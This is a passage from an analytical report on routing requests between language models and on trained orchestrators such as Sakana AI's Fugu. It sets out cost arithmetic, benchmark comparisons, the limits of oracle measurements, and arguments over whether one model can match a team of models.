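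The cascade also has to check the cheap model's answers. If each check costs k, the break-even share rises to (c + k)/C. A check that costs 1 unit raises the average cost to 6 units and the break-even share to 20%. If the check costs 5 units, perhaps because the strong model does the checking, the break-even share rises to 60% and the cascade in the example saves nothing.

A router that sorted the requests perfectly in advance would cost 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.6 units, a little less than the cascade without checks. Its advantage would be larger if the models' prices were closer. If the cheap model cost 5 units, the perfect router would cost 7 units and the cascade 9.

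These sums hold only if the cascade or router makes no mistakes. If, in every 100 requests, the check accepts 5 wrong answers where the strong model would have been right, accuracy falls by 5 percentage points. A claim to have cut costs therefore means little unless the company also reports the accuracy.

### How routers learn

Most routers learn from a table that records which models correctly answered each of thousands of questions. Building this table is expensive because every model has to answer every question. For LLMRouterBench, Li and colleagues paid almost $2,800 in fees and used about 1,000 hours of computing on specialised chips.

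To apply the table to a new request, a router has to find similar past questions. A small language model called an encoder turns each question into a list of several hundred numbers, and questions with similar meanings get similar lists.

A nearest-neighbour router finds the past questions (perhaps 50) whose numbers are closest to those of the new request, and picks the model that did best on them. A clustering router groups the past questions and compares the models on each group in advance. One called Avengers sorts the questions into 64 groups and records which models do well in each, then chooses models for a new request based on the group it most resembles. Neither method requires training a neural network for routing.

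Other routers use classifiers, as ScoutRoute does. Training adjusts the classifiers until their estimates of each model's chance of success fit the table. When several models answer a question correctly, labelling only one as the right choice teaches the router an arbitrary preference. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, avoid this by estimating a separate probability for each model.

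Preference data, the kind of votes used to train RouteLLM, are useful for requests that have no single correct answer, such as a letter of complaint. A common method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each language model a strength and predicts the votes from the difference between strengths. If models A and B have strengths a and b, the chance that A's answer wins is:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

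When two models have equal strengths, the chance is 50%, and a lead of 1 raises it to about 73%. A router needs strengths that depend on the request, because a model that writes good letters may write poor programs.

Any router that estimates how well each model will do can also take price into account. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores each model as (1 − λ)p − λc, where p is its estimated chance of success, c is its cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ is the weight on cost. Suppose one model has an estimated 90% chance of success and costs 1, while another has an 80% chance and costs 0.1. The router picks the expensive model when λ is below 0.1 and the cheap one when λ is above 0.1.

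### Routers against the best single model

In January 2026, Li and colleagues used LLMRouterBench, a benchmark covering 33 models and 21 datasets, to compare ten routers, one of them commercial. Twenty of the models are small and open-weight, with seven to nine billion parameters, and the other 13 are leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The routers that needed training were trained on 70% of the questions and tested on the other 30%. The table gives average accuracy in percent over five random splits. The two groups of models answered different sets of questions, so the columns cannot be compared.

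| | 20 small models | 13 leading models |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 48.8 | 53.5 |
| Best single model | 68.0 (Qwen3-8B) | 66.0 (GPT-5) |
| Best router | 71.9 | 68.6 |
| Best model for each dataset, chosen in hindsight | 73.1 | 69.2 |
| Oracle | 91.6 | 85.7 |

The models complement each other. GPT-5 had the highest average of the leading models, but it solved only 17% of the software repair tasks in SWE-Bench, against 35% for Claude Sonnet 4. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55% and GPT-5 scored 48%. Models with similar accuracy and cost can also differ greatly in speed. On a test of using tools to help a customer, one model took about 262 seconds and a comparable one took about 32.

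Several routers did not beat the best single model. RouterDC, a trained network, scored 61.3% when choosing among the small models, almost seven points below Qwen3-8B. FrugalGPT, the cascade from Stanford, cost less than half as much as GPT-5 but scored six points lower.

The commercial router, from the model marketplace OpenRouter, scored 49.7% on the nine datasets it could complete. GPT-5 averaged 65.6% on the same nine, although OpenRouter could have chosen GPT-5 every time. The comparison is not entirely fair to OpenRouter, because it used its own pool of models and Li and colleagues counted a request as wrong if it still failed after ten attempts. OpenRouter also cost about a quarter less than GPT-5, but that saving is too small to make up for scoring 16 points lower.

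The best router, Avengers-Pro, is a version of Avengers that also considers cost. It scored 2.6 points higher than GPT-5 at slightly lower total cost, and with a different setting it matched GPT-5's accuracy at 31.7% lower cost. This is some evidence against the claim that one laboratory can build everything a general system needs, since combining a laboratory's best model with its rivals' models gave better results than that model alone, without costing more.

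About 70% of Avengers-Pro's gain over GPT-5 came from SWE-Bench, where GPT-5 was weak, so a rule that sent all software repairs to Claude would have done nearly as well. The pool did not include OpenAI's programming version of GPT-5, so the test can't show whether OpenAI could have closed the gap without other companies' models.

When Li and colleagues added models to the pool one by one, the oracle's score rose quickly at first and then hardly at all. A few well-chosen models also did better than a larger random selection, so an intermediary may need contracts with only a handful of suppliers to get most of the available benefit.

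### Why different routers score alike

In June 2026, Lu and colleagues compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks, using six encoders. The top five methods differed by only 0.22 points on average, and none of the differences they could test was statistically significant. The best configurations still trailed the oracle by 10.6 to 29.4 points. Lu and colleagues call this pattern the routing plateau. A plain nearest-neighbour router was among the top three on every benchmark.

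The routers often picked different models, and two good routers could differ on as many as 70% of the questions. Their accuracy still typically differed by only about half a percentage point or less, because the models each router picked correctly answered some questions that the other's picks got wrong, in nearly equal numbers.

Lu and colleagues think that routers mostly learn which models are strong overall and little about individual questions. Their main evidence comes from hard questions, which they define as those that at most three models answer correctly (or at most 30% of the models, in a large pool). These questions made up 9% to 43% of each benchmark but accounted for 53% to 81% of the oracle gap. Many different models answered them correctly, but the routers chose the strongest overall models about as often as they did on other questions.

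The small models in LLMRouterBench gave a similar result. On questions that at most three of the 20 models could answer, two of the best routers picked one of those models about a quarter of the time. Picking at random would succeed at most 15% of the time, so the routers had learned a little about these questions.

Lu and colleagues tested whether the plateau was only due to too little training. They increased the training set from about 23,000 questions to 302,000, used a larger encoder, and trained it together with the router. The combined changes raised the accuracy of eight routers by an average of 1.24 points. More data alone added 0.47 points and a larger encoder alone added 0.13. A nearest-neighbour router that used the same data and the larger encoder, but without training the encoder, matched the average of the eight trained routers. All of them remained about 13 points below the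 oracle.

Lu and colleagues suggest giving routers more than the request, such as the beginning of a model's answer. Bharucha and Pandhare's ScoutRoute already uses some extra information, the internal numbers of a cheap model that has processed the request. But more information may not be enough. Shihab and colleagues tested methods that choose from all the models' finished answers. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the best of these methods scored 89.3%, against 88.7% for the best ordinary router and 97.0% for the oracle. It did not do well on their other tests, and using it meant paying for answers from all eight models in the pool.

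### How much of the oracle gap is real

Luck can raise the oracle's score. In the example with models A and B, neither model could answer 10 of the 100 questions. Suppose those 10 are multiple-choice questions with four options, and someone adds a third model that guesses at random. It would get two or three of them right, which would raise the oracle's score to 92 or 93. No router could gain from this, because nothing in a question indicates that a random guess will be correct.

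Even good models vary from one attempt to the next, because they usually choose words partly at random. Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, works out how much this helps the oracle. Suppose model m has a chance pₘ of answering a particular question correctly. A router that has to choose before seeing any answers can do no better than pick the most reliable model. The oracle succeeds if any model happens to be right:

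best possible router: R = maxₘ pₘ
oracle: U = 1 − Πₘ (1 − pₘ)

If two models each succeed half the time, R is 50% and U is 75%. The formula for U assumes that chance affects each model's results independently.

Chen measured the difference between U and R with 11 open-weight models, using 30 stored answers per question from each model. The difference was 0.37 points on GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), 3.54 on the harder MATH-500, and 5.10 on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions). Marking the GPQA-Diamond answers differently raised that difference to 6.63.

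Luck's share of the gap between a router and the oracle depends on the router, because a better router has a smaller gap. On GSM8K, the best single model scored 96.3%, about three points below the oracle, and luck accounts for only about an eighth of that difference.

Lu and colleagues also checked how much of the oracle's lead over the best router was due to luck. They had nine models answer each of 5,000 questions ten times, and counted a model as correct on a question only if most of its ten answers were right. The oracle's accuracy fell from 82.7% to 81.7%, and about 93% of its lead remained. Majority voting is an imperfect correction, because a model that is right six times out of ten counts as correct, though a router that picks it will be right only 60% of the time.

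A third check used newer models. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, Lee (2026) ran 14 models that were on sale in August 2026 through the same 294 questions twice. The settings were intended to make the answers repeatable, but 5.37% of the scores still changed. In the first run, the best single model failed on 31 questions that another model answered correctly. When Lee required a correct answer in both runs, the number fell only to 29.

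These checks all suggest that luck explains a minor part of the oracle gap, and a larger part on difficult tests such as GPQA. Luck is a bigger problem when comparing routers on small tests. Lee's best single model scored 249 in one run and 252 in the other, a difference of one percentage point, though the system had not changed. A router's one-point win on a test of this size may therefore be due to luck.

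Marking is another source of error. Garg and Sagtani (2026), in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, compared an AI judge with a program that checks for an exact match with the correct answer. Their marks differed by 13 points on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and by 10.3 on the medical test MedQA. The judge gave credit for good explanations, while the program checked only the final answer. A router trained on marks from one method may therefore learn to choose models that score worse under the other.

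Small samples add a statistical problem. The usual confidence interval is not valid if researchers use the same questions to find the best single model and to measure the oracle's lead over it. Shihab and colleagues solve this by subtracting the highest plausible accuracy of any single model from a low estimate of the oracle's accuracy. They tested eight small models on 200 to 300 questions from each of four datasets. They measured leads of 9.7 to 30.7 points for the oracle over the best single model, but could establish leads of only 1.6 to 18.1 points with 95% confidence.

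The best router recovered between 7.5% and 14.4% of the measured lead. After accounting for having compared several options, Shihab and colleagues could not establish that the best of three representative routers beat the best single model on any of the four datasets.

Their method accounts for small samples but not for lucky guesses. Three of the four datasets consist of multiple-choice questions with four options. The cheapest model scored between 30% and 34% on these, not much better than the 25% expected from guessing. On GSM8K, where models calculate a number, guessing hardly helps, and the established lead was still 4.1 points. The possible gain is therefore real, but on some tests it may be much smaller than the usual figures.

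Lee objects on different grounds, arguing that most of the possible gain does not require a learned router. The 294 questions cover seven types of task, including mathematics, programming, extracting data and using tools, in Korean, English and Hindi. A fixed table that assigns one model to each type of task was enough for 21 of the 29 questions on which routing could help. Choosing separately for each language added two more, leaving six for a learned router. The table that Lee finally adopted answered 262 questions correctly for $3.33, while the best single model answered 245 for $7.69.

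These figures probably exaggerate how well a table can perform, because Lee built and scored it on the same questions. With 14 models to choose from and only 42 questions of each type, some models will have been chosen partly by luck. All the questions of each type also come from one source, so the table may reflect quirks of that source's dataset.

In larger studies, task type accounts for much less of the gain from routing. In LLMRouterBench, choosing the best model for each dataset in hindsight captured only about 16% of the possible gain for the leading models and 22% for the small ones. Within each large subject area that Lu and colleagues examined, such as mathematics or reading comprehension, the best router still trailed the oracle by 6.5 to 15.6 points. Shihab and colleagues compared their routers with the best single model for each dataset, so all of the lead they measured comes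 from choosing between models within one type of task.

Lee's result may differ because the models were newer or because the table fitted these questions too well, and a test on new questions would show which. The studies agree more about real routers than about the oracle. The best routers in LLMRouterBench scored close to a table that assigns one model to each dataset, and Li and colleagues suspect that much of what routers achieve comes from recognising the subject. The models also differ reliably on individual questions within a subject, but no router has yet made much use of this.

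Better routers may still be possible. Shihab and colleagues point out that a router's failure shows only that its own method found no useful pattern in the requests. Until someone finds such a pattern, an intermediary's accuracy advantage comes largely from knowing which model is good at which subject. Competitors can easily copy that knowledge, and a laboratory can remove much of the advantage by improving its model in one or two weak subjects.

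### Long tasks and newer models

Nearly all of these tests use single questions whose answers a program or an AI judge can mark. A job like the heat pump report takes many steps, and a system could choose a model again at each one, so small improvements might add up. In the earlier example of ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time, increasing each step's success rate to 96% would raise the chance of finishing from about 60% to 66%.

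Switching also has a drawback, because the new model has to read another model's work and may misunderstand it. LLMRouterBench includes some longer tasks, such as the software repairs in SWE-Bench, but its routers choose one model for the whole task. Tests that allow only one choice per task cannot measure either effect. Tests of trained orchestrators, which can use several models on the same task, come closer to measuring them.

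The model pools are mostly out of date as well. The leading models in LLMRouterBench date from 2025. The pool Lu and colleagues assembled for their own benchmark contains no flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and Chen used only open-weight models. Lee's pool is the most recent, with GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A perfect router could have gained almost 10 points on Lee's questions, compared with almost 20 for the leading models in LLMRouterBench. The questions were different, so this does not show that routing between newer models gains less.

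Better models limit what a router can add on any fixed test, because the gain cannot exceed the share of questions that the best single model gets wrong. If that model scores 97%, a router can add at most three points. When Lu and colleagues kept only the questions that at least half of the models could answer, the gap between the best router and the oracle shrank to between 2.8 and 5.7 points. Routers can therefore improve accuracy most on work that the best model often gets wrong, but it is also hardest to predict which model to choose for those questions.

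## Tests of models trained to direct other models

A router that makes one choice per task can never beat the oracle, because each correct answer has to come from a model in the pool. An orchestrator isn't limited in this way, because it can have one model finish what another began or combine two partly correct answers into a correct one. It might therefore solve tasks that no model in its pool can solve alone. This makes tests of trained orchestrators more directly relevant to the patchwork hypothesis than tests of routers, as long as the orchestrator's advantage doesn't come simply from using more computing power.

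In an early project called ToolOrchestra, presented in November 2025, researchers at Nvidia and the University of Hong Kong trained a model with eight billion parameters to call a search engine, a code interpreter, smaller specialised models and OpenAI's much larger GPT-5. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many academic fields, this director model scored 37.1%, compared with 35.1% for GPT-5 alone, and its runs cost less than half as much. Newer single models soon scored higher. By June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 49.8% without a director, according to Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026).

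Sakana AI, a Japanese company, released Fugu that month in two versions. Plain Fugu is built for speed and picks one worker at each step, while Fugu-Ultra takes longer and writes a plan for several workers. Both direct a pool of models that includes Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Customers call either version as if it were a single model. In its launch statement, *Sakana Fugu*, the company argued that the most powerful AI systems will be "collaborative ecosystems" rather than "isolated monoliths".

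### How Fugu picks a worker

Fugu grew out of Trinity, a research system that Xu, Sun and colleagues at Sakana AI described in December 2025. In Trinity, a very small language model read the conversation at each turn, then chose another model and gave it one of three roles. The Thinker planned, the Worker carried out the job, and the Verifier checked the result. Fugu chooses only the model, not a role, which makes the decision simpler and faster.

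Before a language model produces a word, it turns its input into a long list of numbers called the hidden state. Normally the model's last component converts the hidden state into a score for every possible next word. Fugu has a small extra component that converts the hidden state into one score for each worker, and the system uses those scores to choose which worker gets the request. Choosing takes little time because Fugu doesn't have to write any text. ScoutRoute uses a model's internal numbers in a similar way, but Fugu can choose again after every turn of a long task.

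Sakana AI trained only a tiny part of the underlying language model. Any table of weights W can be split into three parts:

W = U Σ Vᵀ

U and Vᵀ hold directions, and Σ holds the strength of each direction. Training changed the small extra component and the strengths in some of the tables, but not the directions.

In the first stage of training, Sakana AI ran every worker several times on each of a large collection of questions with known answers, covering programming, mathematics, reasoning and the use of tools. Averaging a worker's results on one question gives a score r̄ⱼ for worker j. The company then turned the scores into target probabilities:

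p(j) = exp(r̄ⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(r̄ₖ/τ)

The number τ controls how strongly the target favours the best worker. Suppose three workers score 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2 on a question and τ is 0.2. The targets are then 72%, 27% and 1%, so Fugu learns that the second worker is a reasonable choice and the third is a bad one. If the label named only the best worker, Fugu would learn to treat the other two as equally wrong.

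Sakana AI observed that some worker models plan well but are unreliable when they edit files or respond to error messages, while others do less well on reasoning tests but perform better in a real programming session. Single questions can miss these differences, so the second stage of training used complete jobs built from sessions in the programming tools Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode. Each job scored 1 if the work was finished at the end and 0 if it wasn't.

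Sakana AI used an evolutionary search for this stage, as it had for Trinity. The search makes slightly different copies of Fugu's trainable numbers, tests each copy on the jobs several times, and combines the changes from the most successful copies, giving more weight to the best. It then starts again from the result. The method suits Fugu because Fugu has few numbers to adjust. It also needs only the final outcome of each job, so nobody has to work out which of 30 choices of worker caused a failure.

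For example, one task in Terminal-Bench, a test of work done through a computer's command line, was to merge two versions of a program. Fugu had GPT-5.5 fetch the files and start the merge. When the merge failed because the versions conflicted, Fugu switched to Opus 4.8, which rechecked the earlier work, found that neither version contained the right rule, and worked out the correct one.

### How Fugu-Ultra writes a plan

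Fugu-Ultra was developed from the Conductor, which Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues at Sakana AI also introduced in December 2025. The Conductor is a language model that writes its plans in ordinary language. Fugu-Ultra's plans have up to five steps. Each step has a subtask, the number of the worker that will do it, and an access list of the earlier results that worker may read. The output of the last step is the answer.

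A question in Humanity's Last Exam asked for the outcome of a particular situation in the computer game *Heroes of Might and Magic III*. In outline, Fugu-Ultra's plan was:

| Step | Subtask | Worker | Access list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Solve the problem | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Empty |
| 2 | Solve the problem independently | GPT-5.5 | Empty |
| 3 | Combine the two attempts into one answer | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Steps 1 and 2 |

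Gemini got a defence statistic wrong in its first attempt, and GPT-5.5 misapplied one of the game's rules. In the last step, Gemini identified which part of each attempt was right and produced the correct answer. Both attempts were wrong, so no router could have answered the question by choosing between them. On an advanced geometry question, Fugu-Ultra instead gave the last step to GPT-5.5, which settled a disagreement between Gemini and Opus over a whole number. Sakana AI contrasts this with older designs in which the same model always writes the final answer, so the whole group does badly wherever that model is weak.

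The reward for a plan has three levels. A plan that the software cannot read earns 0, a readable plan that leads to a wrong answer earns 0.5, and one that leads to a correct answer earns 1. The training method, called GRPO, has the model write a group of plans for the same question and compares each plan's reward rᵢ with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

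If four plans earn rewards of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, their values of A are about 0.90, 0.90, −0.30 and −1.51. Training makes plans with positive values more likely and plans with negative values less likely. When every plan in a group earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from comparing them, so questions that any plan can solve contribute little to training.

This reward doesn't depend on cost, so a five-step plan that uses the most expensive workers earns as much as a single call that gets the same answer. Uno-Orchestra's designers, by contrast, gave their orchestrator a higher reward for cheaper delegation. Fugu-Ultra's reward therefore doesn't encourage it to keep costs down, which matters when comparing it with a single model.

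The orchestrator may also name itself as a worker. *Sakana Fugu*, Sakana AI's April 2026 announcement of a trial version, describes letting a Fugu model read the result of its first plan, judge that it had fallen short, and write another plan to correct it. The operator can allow more rounds without retraining the model, though this uses more computing. Sakana AI calls Fugu a small language model, but according to the news summary *Fugu blends models task by task*, the company has not disclosed which model it trained to make Fugu-Ultra.

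### Orchestration collapse

Workers that only answer questions are easy to keep apart. It is harder when they search files, run programs and change things, because any worker may make a tool call at any time, and the result has to return to that worker. The software therefore keeps a record of the current plan, including which worker is doing what and which workers may read each result.

If all the workers shared one transcript, the later ones would read everything the first one had tried. Sakana AI found that the later workers then mostly repeat or extend the first one's approach, a problem it calls *orchestration collapse*. The customer therefore pays for three models but gets few ideas beyond the first one's.

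To prevent this, Fugu-Ultra hides the workers' actions from each other within a plan. A worker sees its own tool calls and any earlier results on its access list. Workers can also see the tool calls made under earlier plans in the same conversation. Otherwise, in a long conversation, every worker would have to find the same files again after each new message from the user.

One SWE-Bench Pro task, a fix to a program called Teleport, shows the purpose of the rule. Users who added a second login device got an error from the server. Opus 4.8 traced the error through the server's code and into an outside library without finding the cause. Fugu-Ultra then asked GPT-5.5 to examine the problem from scratch, and GPT-5.5 found the fault in the user's own program, where two processes were reading input at the same time. Opus used this finding to write the correct fix.

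Sakana AI gives no figures for how well Fugu-Ultra does with and without the rule, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The example also doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 succeeded because it came from another company or because it hadn't read Opus's failed attempt. A second copy of Opus with an empty transcript might have found the same bug.

### Fugu against its own workers

Sakana AI compared both versions of Fugu with the three best-known workers on 11 benchmarks. The last column below gives the highest score among those workers, which is what a customer could have achieved by picking the best of them for each benchmark in hindsight. Scores are percentages or out of 100.

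| | Fugu-Ultra | Fugu | Best worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 73.7 | 59.0 | 69.2 (Opus 4.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line jobs) | 82.1 | 80.2 | 78.2 (GPT-5.5) |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 93.2 | 92.9 | 88.5 (Gemini 3.1) |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (harder problems) | 90.8 | 87.8 | 88.4 (GPT-5.5) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 50.0 | 47.2 | 49.8 (Opus 4.8) |
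| CharXiv Reasoning (reading charts) | 86.6 | 85.1 | 84.2 (Opus 4.8) |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 95.5 | 95.5 | 94.3 (Gemini 3.1) |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 58.7 | 60.1 | 58.9 (Gemini 3.1) |
| τ³ Banking (customer service) | 20.6 | 21.7 | 20.6 (Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5) |
| Long Context Reasoning | 73.3 | 74.7 | 74.3 (GPT-5.5) |
| MRCRv2 (finding items in long texts) | 93.6 | 86.6 | 94.8 (GPT-5.5) |
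| Average | 74.4 | 71.9 | 72.8 |

Fugu-Ultra leads every worker on seven benchmarks, ties on one and trails on three. Some of the leads are tiny. Its 0.2-point lead on Humanity's Last Exam amounts to five questions out of 2,500, and its 1.2-point lead on GPQA Diamond amounts to two or three out of 198.

The programming results are more impressive, especially the 4.5-point lead on SWE-Bench Pro. Plain Fugu could call Opus 4.8 but scored ten points below it on the same test, about the same as GPT-5.5 alone (58.6). It would have done much better by sending every repair to Opus. Plain Fugu also scored lower than Opus on MRCRv2, where GPT-5.5 was the best worker. Its failures resemble those of the routers in LLMRouterBench that could not match the best single model in their pool.

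Averaging scores from such different tests gives only a rough idea of where the gain comes from. GPT-5.5 has the highest average of the three workers, 70.5, and Fugu-Ultra's is 3.9 points higher. A fixed rule that assigned the best worker to each benchmark would have beaten GPT-5.5 by 2.3 points, and plain Fugu beat it by only 1.4. So plain Fugu, much like the best learned routers, did no better overall than a good fixed rule, while Fugu-Ultra did somewhat better.

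Both versions of Fugu used GPT-5.5 most on Terminal-Bench and Gemini most on GPQA Diamond, the benchmarks on which those models lead. Within Humanity's Last Exam, Fugu-Ultra sent most mathematics questions to GPT-5.5 and most chemistry and biology questions to Gemini. SciOrch, presented in June 2026, is an orchestrator for scientific questions. In six of nine disciplines, it also called the best single model for that discipline most often, a choice it could have made from the subject alone. In the other three, it relied most on models that were not the strongest alone. Those models may have worked well in a team, or the orchestrator may have chosen poorly.

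Sakana AI ran its own tests of Fugu but took most of the workers' scores from their makers or from public leaderboards, so the test conditions differ. On LiveCodeBench, for instance, Sakana AI fixed a fault in its marking software that made some valid programs fail, while the workers' scores came from another company's tests. On SciCode, it updated the software packages for the same reason and took the workers' scores from an outside leaderboard.

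A model's score can change between reports by more than the gains at issue. In April Sakana AI gave Gemini 3.1 a score of 48.4 on SWE-Bench Pro, and in June it used Google's own figure of 54.2. That 5.8-point difference is larger than Fugu-Ultra's lead over Opus. On LiveCodeBench, Fugu-Ultra scored 93.2 in both reports, but its lead over the best worker grew from 0.8 to 4.7 points because the workers' scores fell. Gemini's score, for example, fell from 90.3 to 88.5.

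LiveCodeBench Pro is a better comparison because Sakana AI ran the workers itself and gave them five retries when they ran out of time or space. Fugu-Ultra scored 2.4 points higher than GPT-5.5, and plain Fugu scored 0.6 points lower. These results support a modest advantage for planned cooperation on hard programming problems, though a smaller one than in the SWE-Bench Pro results.

### Longer and less usual tasks

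Sakana AI also ran several experiments comparing Fugu with the three workers under the same conditions. It hid the workers' names, calling them Models A, B and C, and changed the order from one experiment to the next.

In AutoResearch, an agent tries to improve the program that trains a small language model. The agent changes the program, runs it, and keeps the change if the trained model predicts new text better. The score is the number of bits the model needs per byte of text, so lower is better. Each system ran 123 experiments over about 14 hours, and Sakana AI repeated the whole process three times with different random seeds.

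| | Average of three runs | Standard deviation | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu-Ultra | 0.9774 | 0.0019 | 0.9748 |
| Model C | 0.9781 | 0.0011 | 0.9766 |
| Model B | 0.9793 | 0.0025 | 0.9758 |
| Model A | 0.9822 | 0.0017 | 0.9799 |

Fugu-Ultra's lead over Model C is 0.0007, less than half the standard deviation of Fugu-Ultra's three runs. With so few runs, the uncertainty in the difference between the two averages is about 0.0013, nearly twice the lead. Sakana AI presents the result as an improvement in both peak performance and consistency, but Models A and C both varied less than Fugu-Ultra from run to run. The experiment gives some reason to prefer Fugu-Ultra to Model A, but it doesn't show whether Fugu-Ultra is better than Model C.

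A larger difference appeared on classical Japanese letters, whose writers scattered the characters across the page. An expert had marked the correct reading order on 25 pages. Each system wrote a program to predict the order, and a search procedure tried variations and kept the best ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Fugu-Ultra's program averaged 0.776, the best worker's 0.642 and plain Fugu's 0.473. One worker never completed the search. An advantage of this task is that models are unlikely to have seen its answers in training. But the search appears to have selected programs by their scores on the same 25 pages, so the programs may do worse on other letters.

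In another experiment, each system had one attempt to write a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. The programs by Fugu-Ultra, plain Fugu and one worker solved all 300 test cubes, while the other two workers' programs crashed before solving any. Fugu-Ultra's solutions averaged 19.72 moves and the successful worker's averaged 19.76. If one attempt can show any benefit from orchestration, the main one here was avoiding a broken program. A single model could also do that by running its program and fixing the errors.

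Sakana AI also had the systems trade one company's shares using 50 weeks of past prices. Fugu-Ultra gained 19.4% on average and the others less than 15%, but its five runs had a standard deviation of about six percentage points, and trading one stock for one year is a poor test of judgement. In chess played without sight of the board, plain Fugu beat all three workers and a chess program limited to the level of a strong club player. The company selected those four games as illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate how often Fugu would win.

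### Newer versions and newer rivals

Fugu's scores have risen quickly, largely because other laboratories have improved the worker models it directs. The trial version of Fugu-Ultra scored 54.2 on SWE-Bench Pro in April, against 53.4 for its best worker, Opus 4.6. The June version scored 73.7, against 69.2 for Opus 4.8. Fugu-Ultra therefore gained 19.5 points in two months, while its best worker's score rose by 15.8.

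Sakana AI's *Announcing Fugu-Ultra v1.1 and Claude Code interface for Fugu* introduced the next version in July, again with newer worker models. It scored up to 7.9 points higher than its predecessor and beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on complex programming and reasoning tasks, although Fable was not in its pool of workers. The Decoder's *Sakana claims its AI model router Fugu Ultra v1.1 now beats Fable* reports that critics of the first version had complained of poor results, slow answers and heavy token use.

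The current version, Fugu Ultra v2, dates from 11 September 2026. Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu Max and Fugu Ultra v2* (2026) reports that it had the best or joint-best score on five of eight benchmarks. On Chartography, a test of interpreting charts and other visual data, it scored 48.3, compared with 29.5 for Fable 5 and 27.3 for Claude Opus 5. That lead is far too large for small differences in testing conditions to explain. However, another of the five top scores was on SWEFish, a private benchmark that Sakana AI built from its own programming work.

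These results compare Fugu Ultra v2 with rival products rather than with its own workers. Sakana AI says the pool excludes Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, but does not list the whole pool. If one specialised worker reads charts extremely well, the Chartography result may be due more to that worker than to cooperation between models. Even so, beating the strongest single model on the market counts against the claim that one model will do every task best. The results would support patchwork AGI only if the system also solved tasks that none of its workers could solve alone.

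Fugu Max, released on the same day, is designed for low cost and directs Sakana AI's largest pool of models, many of them open-weight. It charges $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, and had the best score on six of ten benchmarks among models in a similar price range. The cost of a finished job also depends on how many tokens a system uses, and one system may use several times as many as another.

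Sakana AI expects to need about two weeks to train and test a new version of Fugu after a major model comes out, according to its product page, *Sakana Fugu multi-agent system as a model*. During that time, Fugu may perform worse than a model that anyone can buy directly. In early December 2026, the current version of Fugu Ultra was still v2. The written results on the page include no scores for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4, now the strongest public models, so the September lead may no longer hold.

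### Would one model do as well with the same budget?

The main objection to all these results is that Fugu-Ultra can call up to five workers and let each use tools without limit, while a single model usually gets one attempt. According to The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos* (2026), the AI researcher Ethan Mollick found that Fugu-Ultra took 30 minutes on his usual coding tests and that its results were fine but not as good as Fable's. Another early user used up a five-hour allowance on a single request. The three workers in Sakana AI's comparison also used a good deal of computing, since they ran at their highest reasoning settings, but the company has published no comparison at equal tokens or equal cost.

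Suppose a checker can always recognise a correct answer, and that attempts are independent. If model A answers a question correctly with probability p and model B with probability q, the chances of getting at least one correct answer are:

two attempts by A: 1 − (1 − p)²
one attempt by each: 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

On any one question, a second attempt by the stronger model raises the chance of success more than an attempt by the weaker one. If model A succeeds 60% of the time on every question and model B 50%, two attempts by A have an 84% chance of at least one success, compared with 80% for one attempt by each.

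The result changes if the models are good at different questions. Suppose A succeeds 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% on the other half, while B succeeds 50% of the time on all of them. The averages are still 60% and 50%. But the chance of at least one correct answer is now 75% with two attempts by A and 80% with one attempt by each model. A's second attempt adds less because A tends to succeed or fail on the same questions both times. Trying a weaker model from another company can therefore help more than trying the best model again.

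The router tests give some support to this second case, since Lee found that the best model's weaknesses were fairly stable across runs. But real orchestrators don't have perfect checkers. When the system has to judge the attempts itself, a weaker model's wrong answer can also lead it to reject a right one.

In a design called Mixture-of-Agents, several models answer a question and another model combines their answers. The best-known result against mixing models comes from *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025), by Wenzhe Li and colleagues at Princeton. They tested a variant called Self-MoA, which combines the same number of answers from the best model alone. Self-MoA beat the mixed group by 6.6 points on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of following instructions, and by 3.8 points on average across tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning about programs. Adding weaker models made the answers more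 varied but lowered their average quality, which mattered more.

The Self-MoA results seriously challenge any claim that variety is valuable in itself, but they are less damaging to the case for Fugu. The Princeton tests mostly used open-weight models from 2024, some much weaker than others. Fugu's main workers have similar overall scores, so replacing one with another lowers quality less. Fugu-Ultra also learns which worker to use and which one should write the final answer, while the mixed groups in the Princeton tests used every model on every question.

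Information theory supplies a more general argument for a single agent. Let X be all the material for a task, M a message that a worker writes after reading it, and Y the correct answer. If the message depends only on the material, it can't contain more information about the answer than the material does:

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; X)

Here I measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another. The inequality implies that a model that reads everything is at least as well informed as an orchestrator that reads only its workers' summaries. In practice, models make poor use of very long texts, so a short, accurate summary may help them more than the full material. A rival company's worker also draws on knowledge from its own training, so its message depends on more than X. The inequality is therefore an argument against using a team of identical copies, but only a partial argument against using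 a team of different models.

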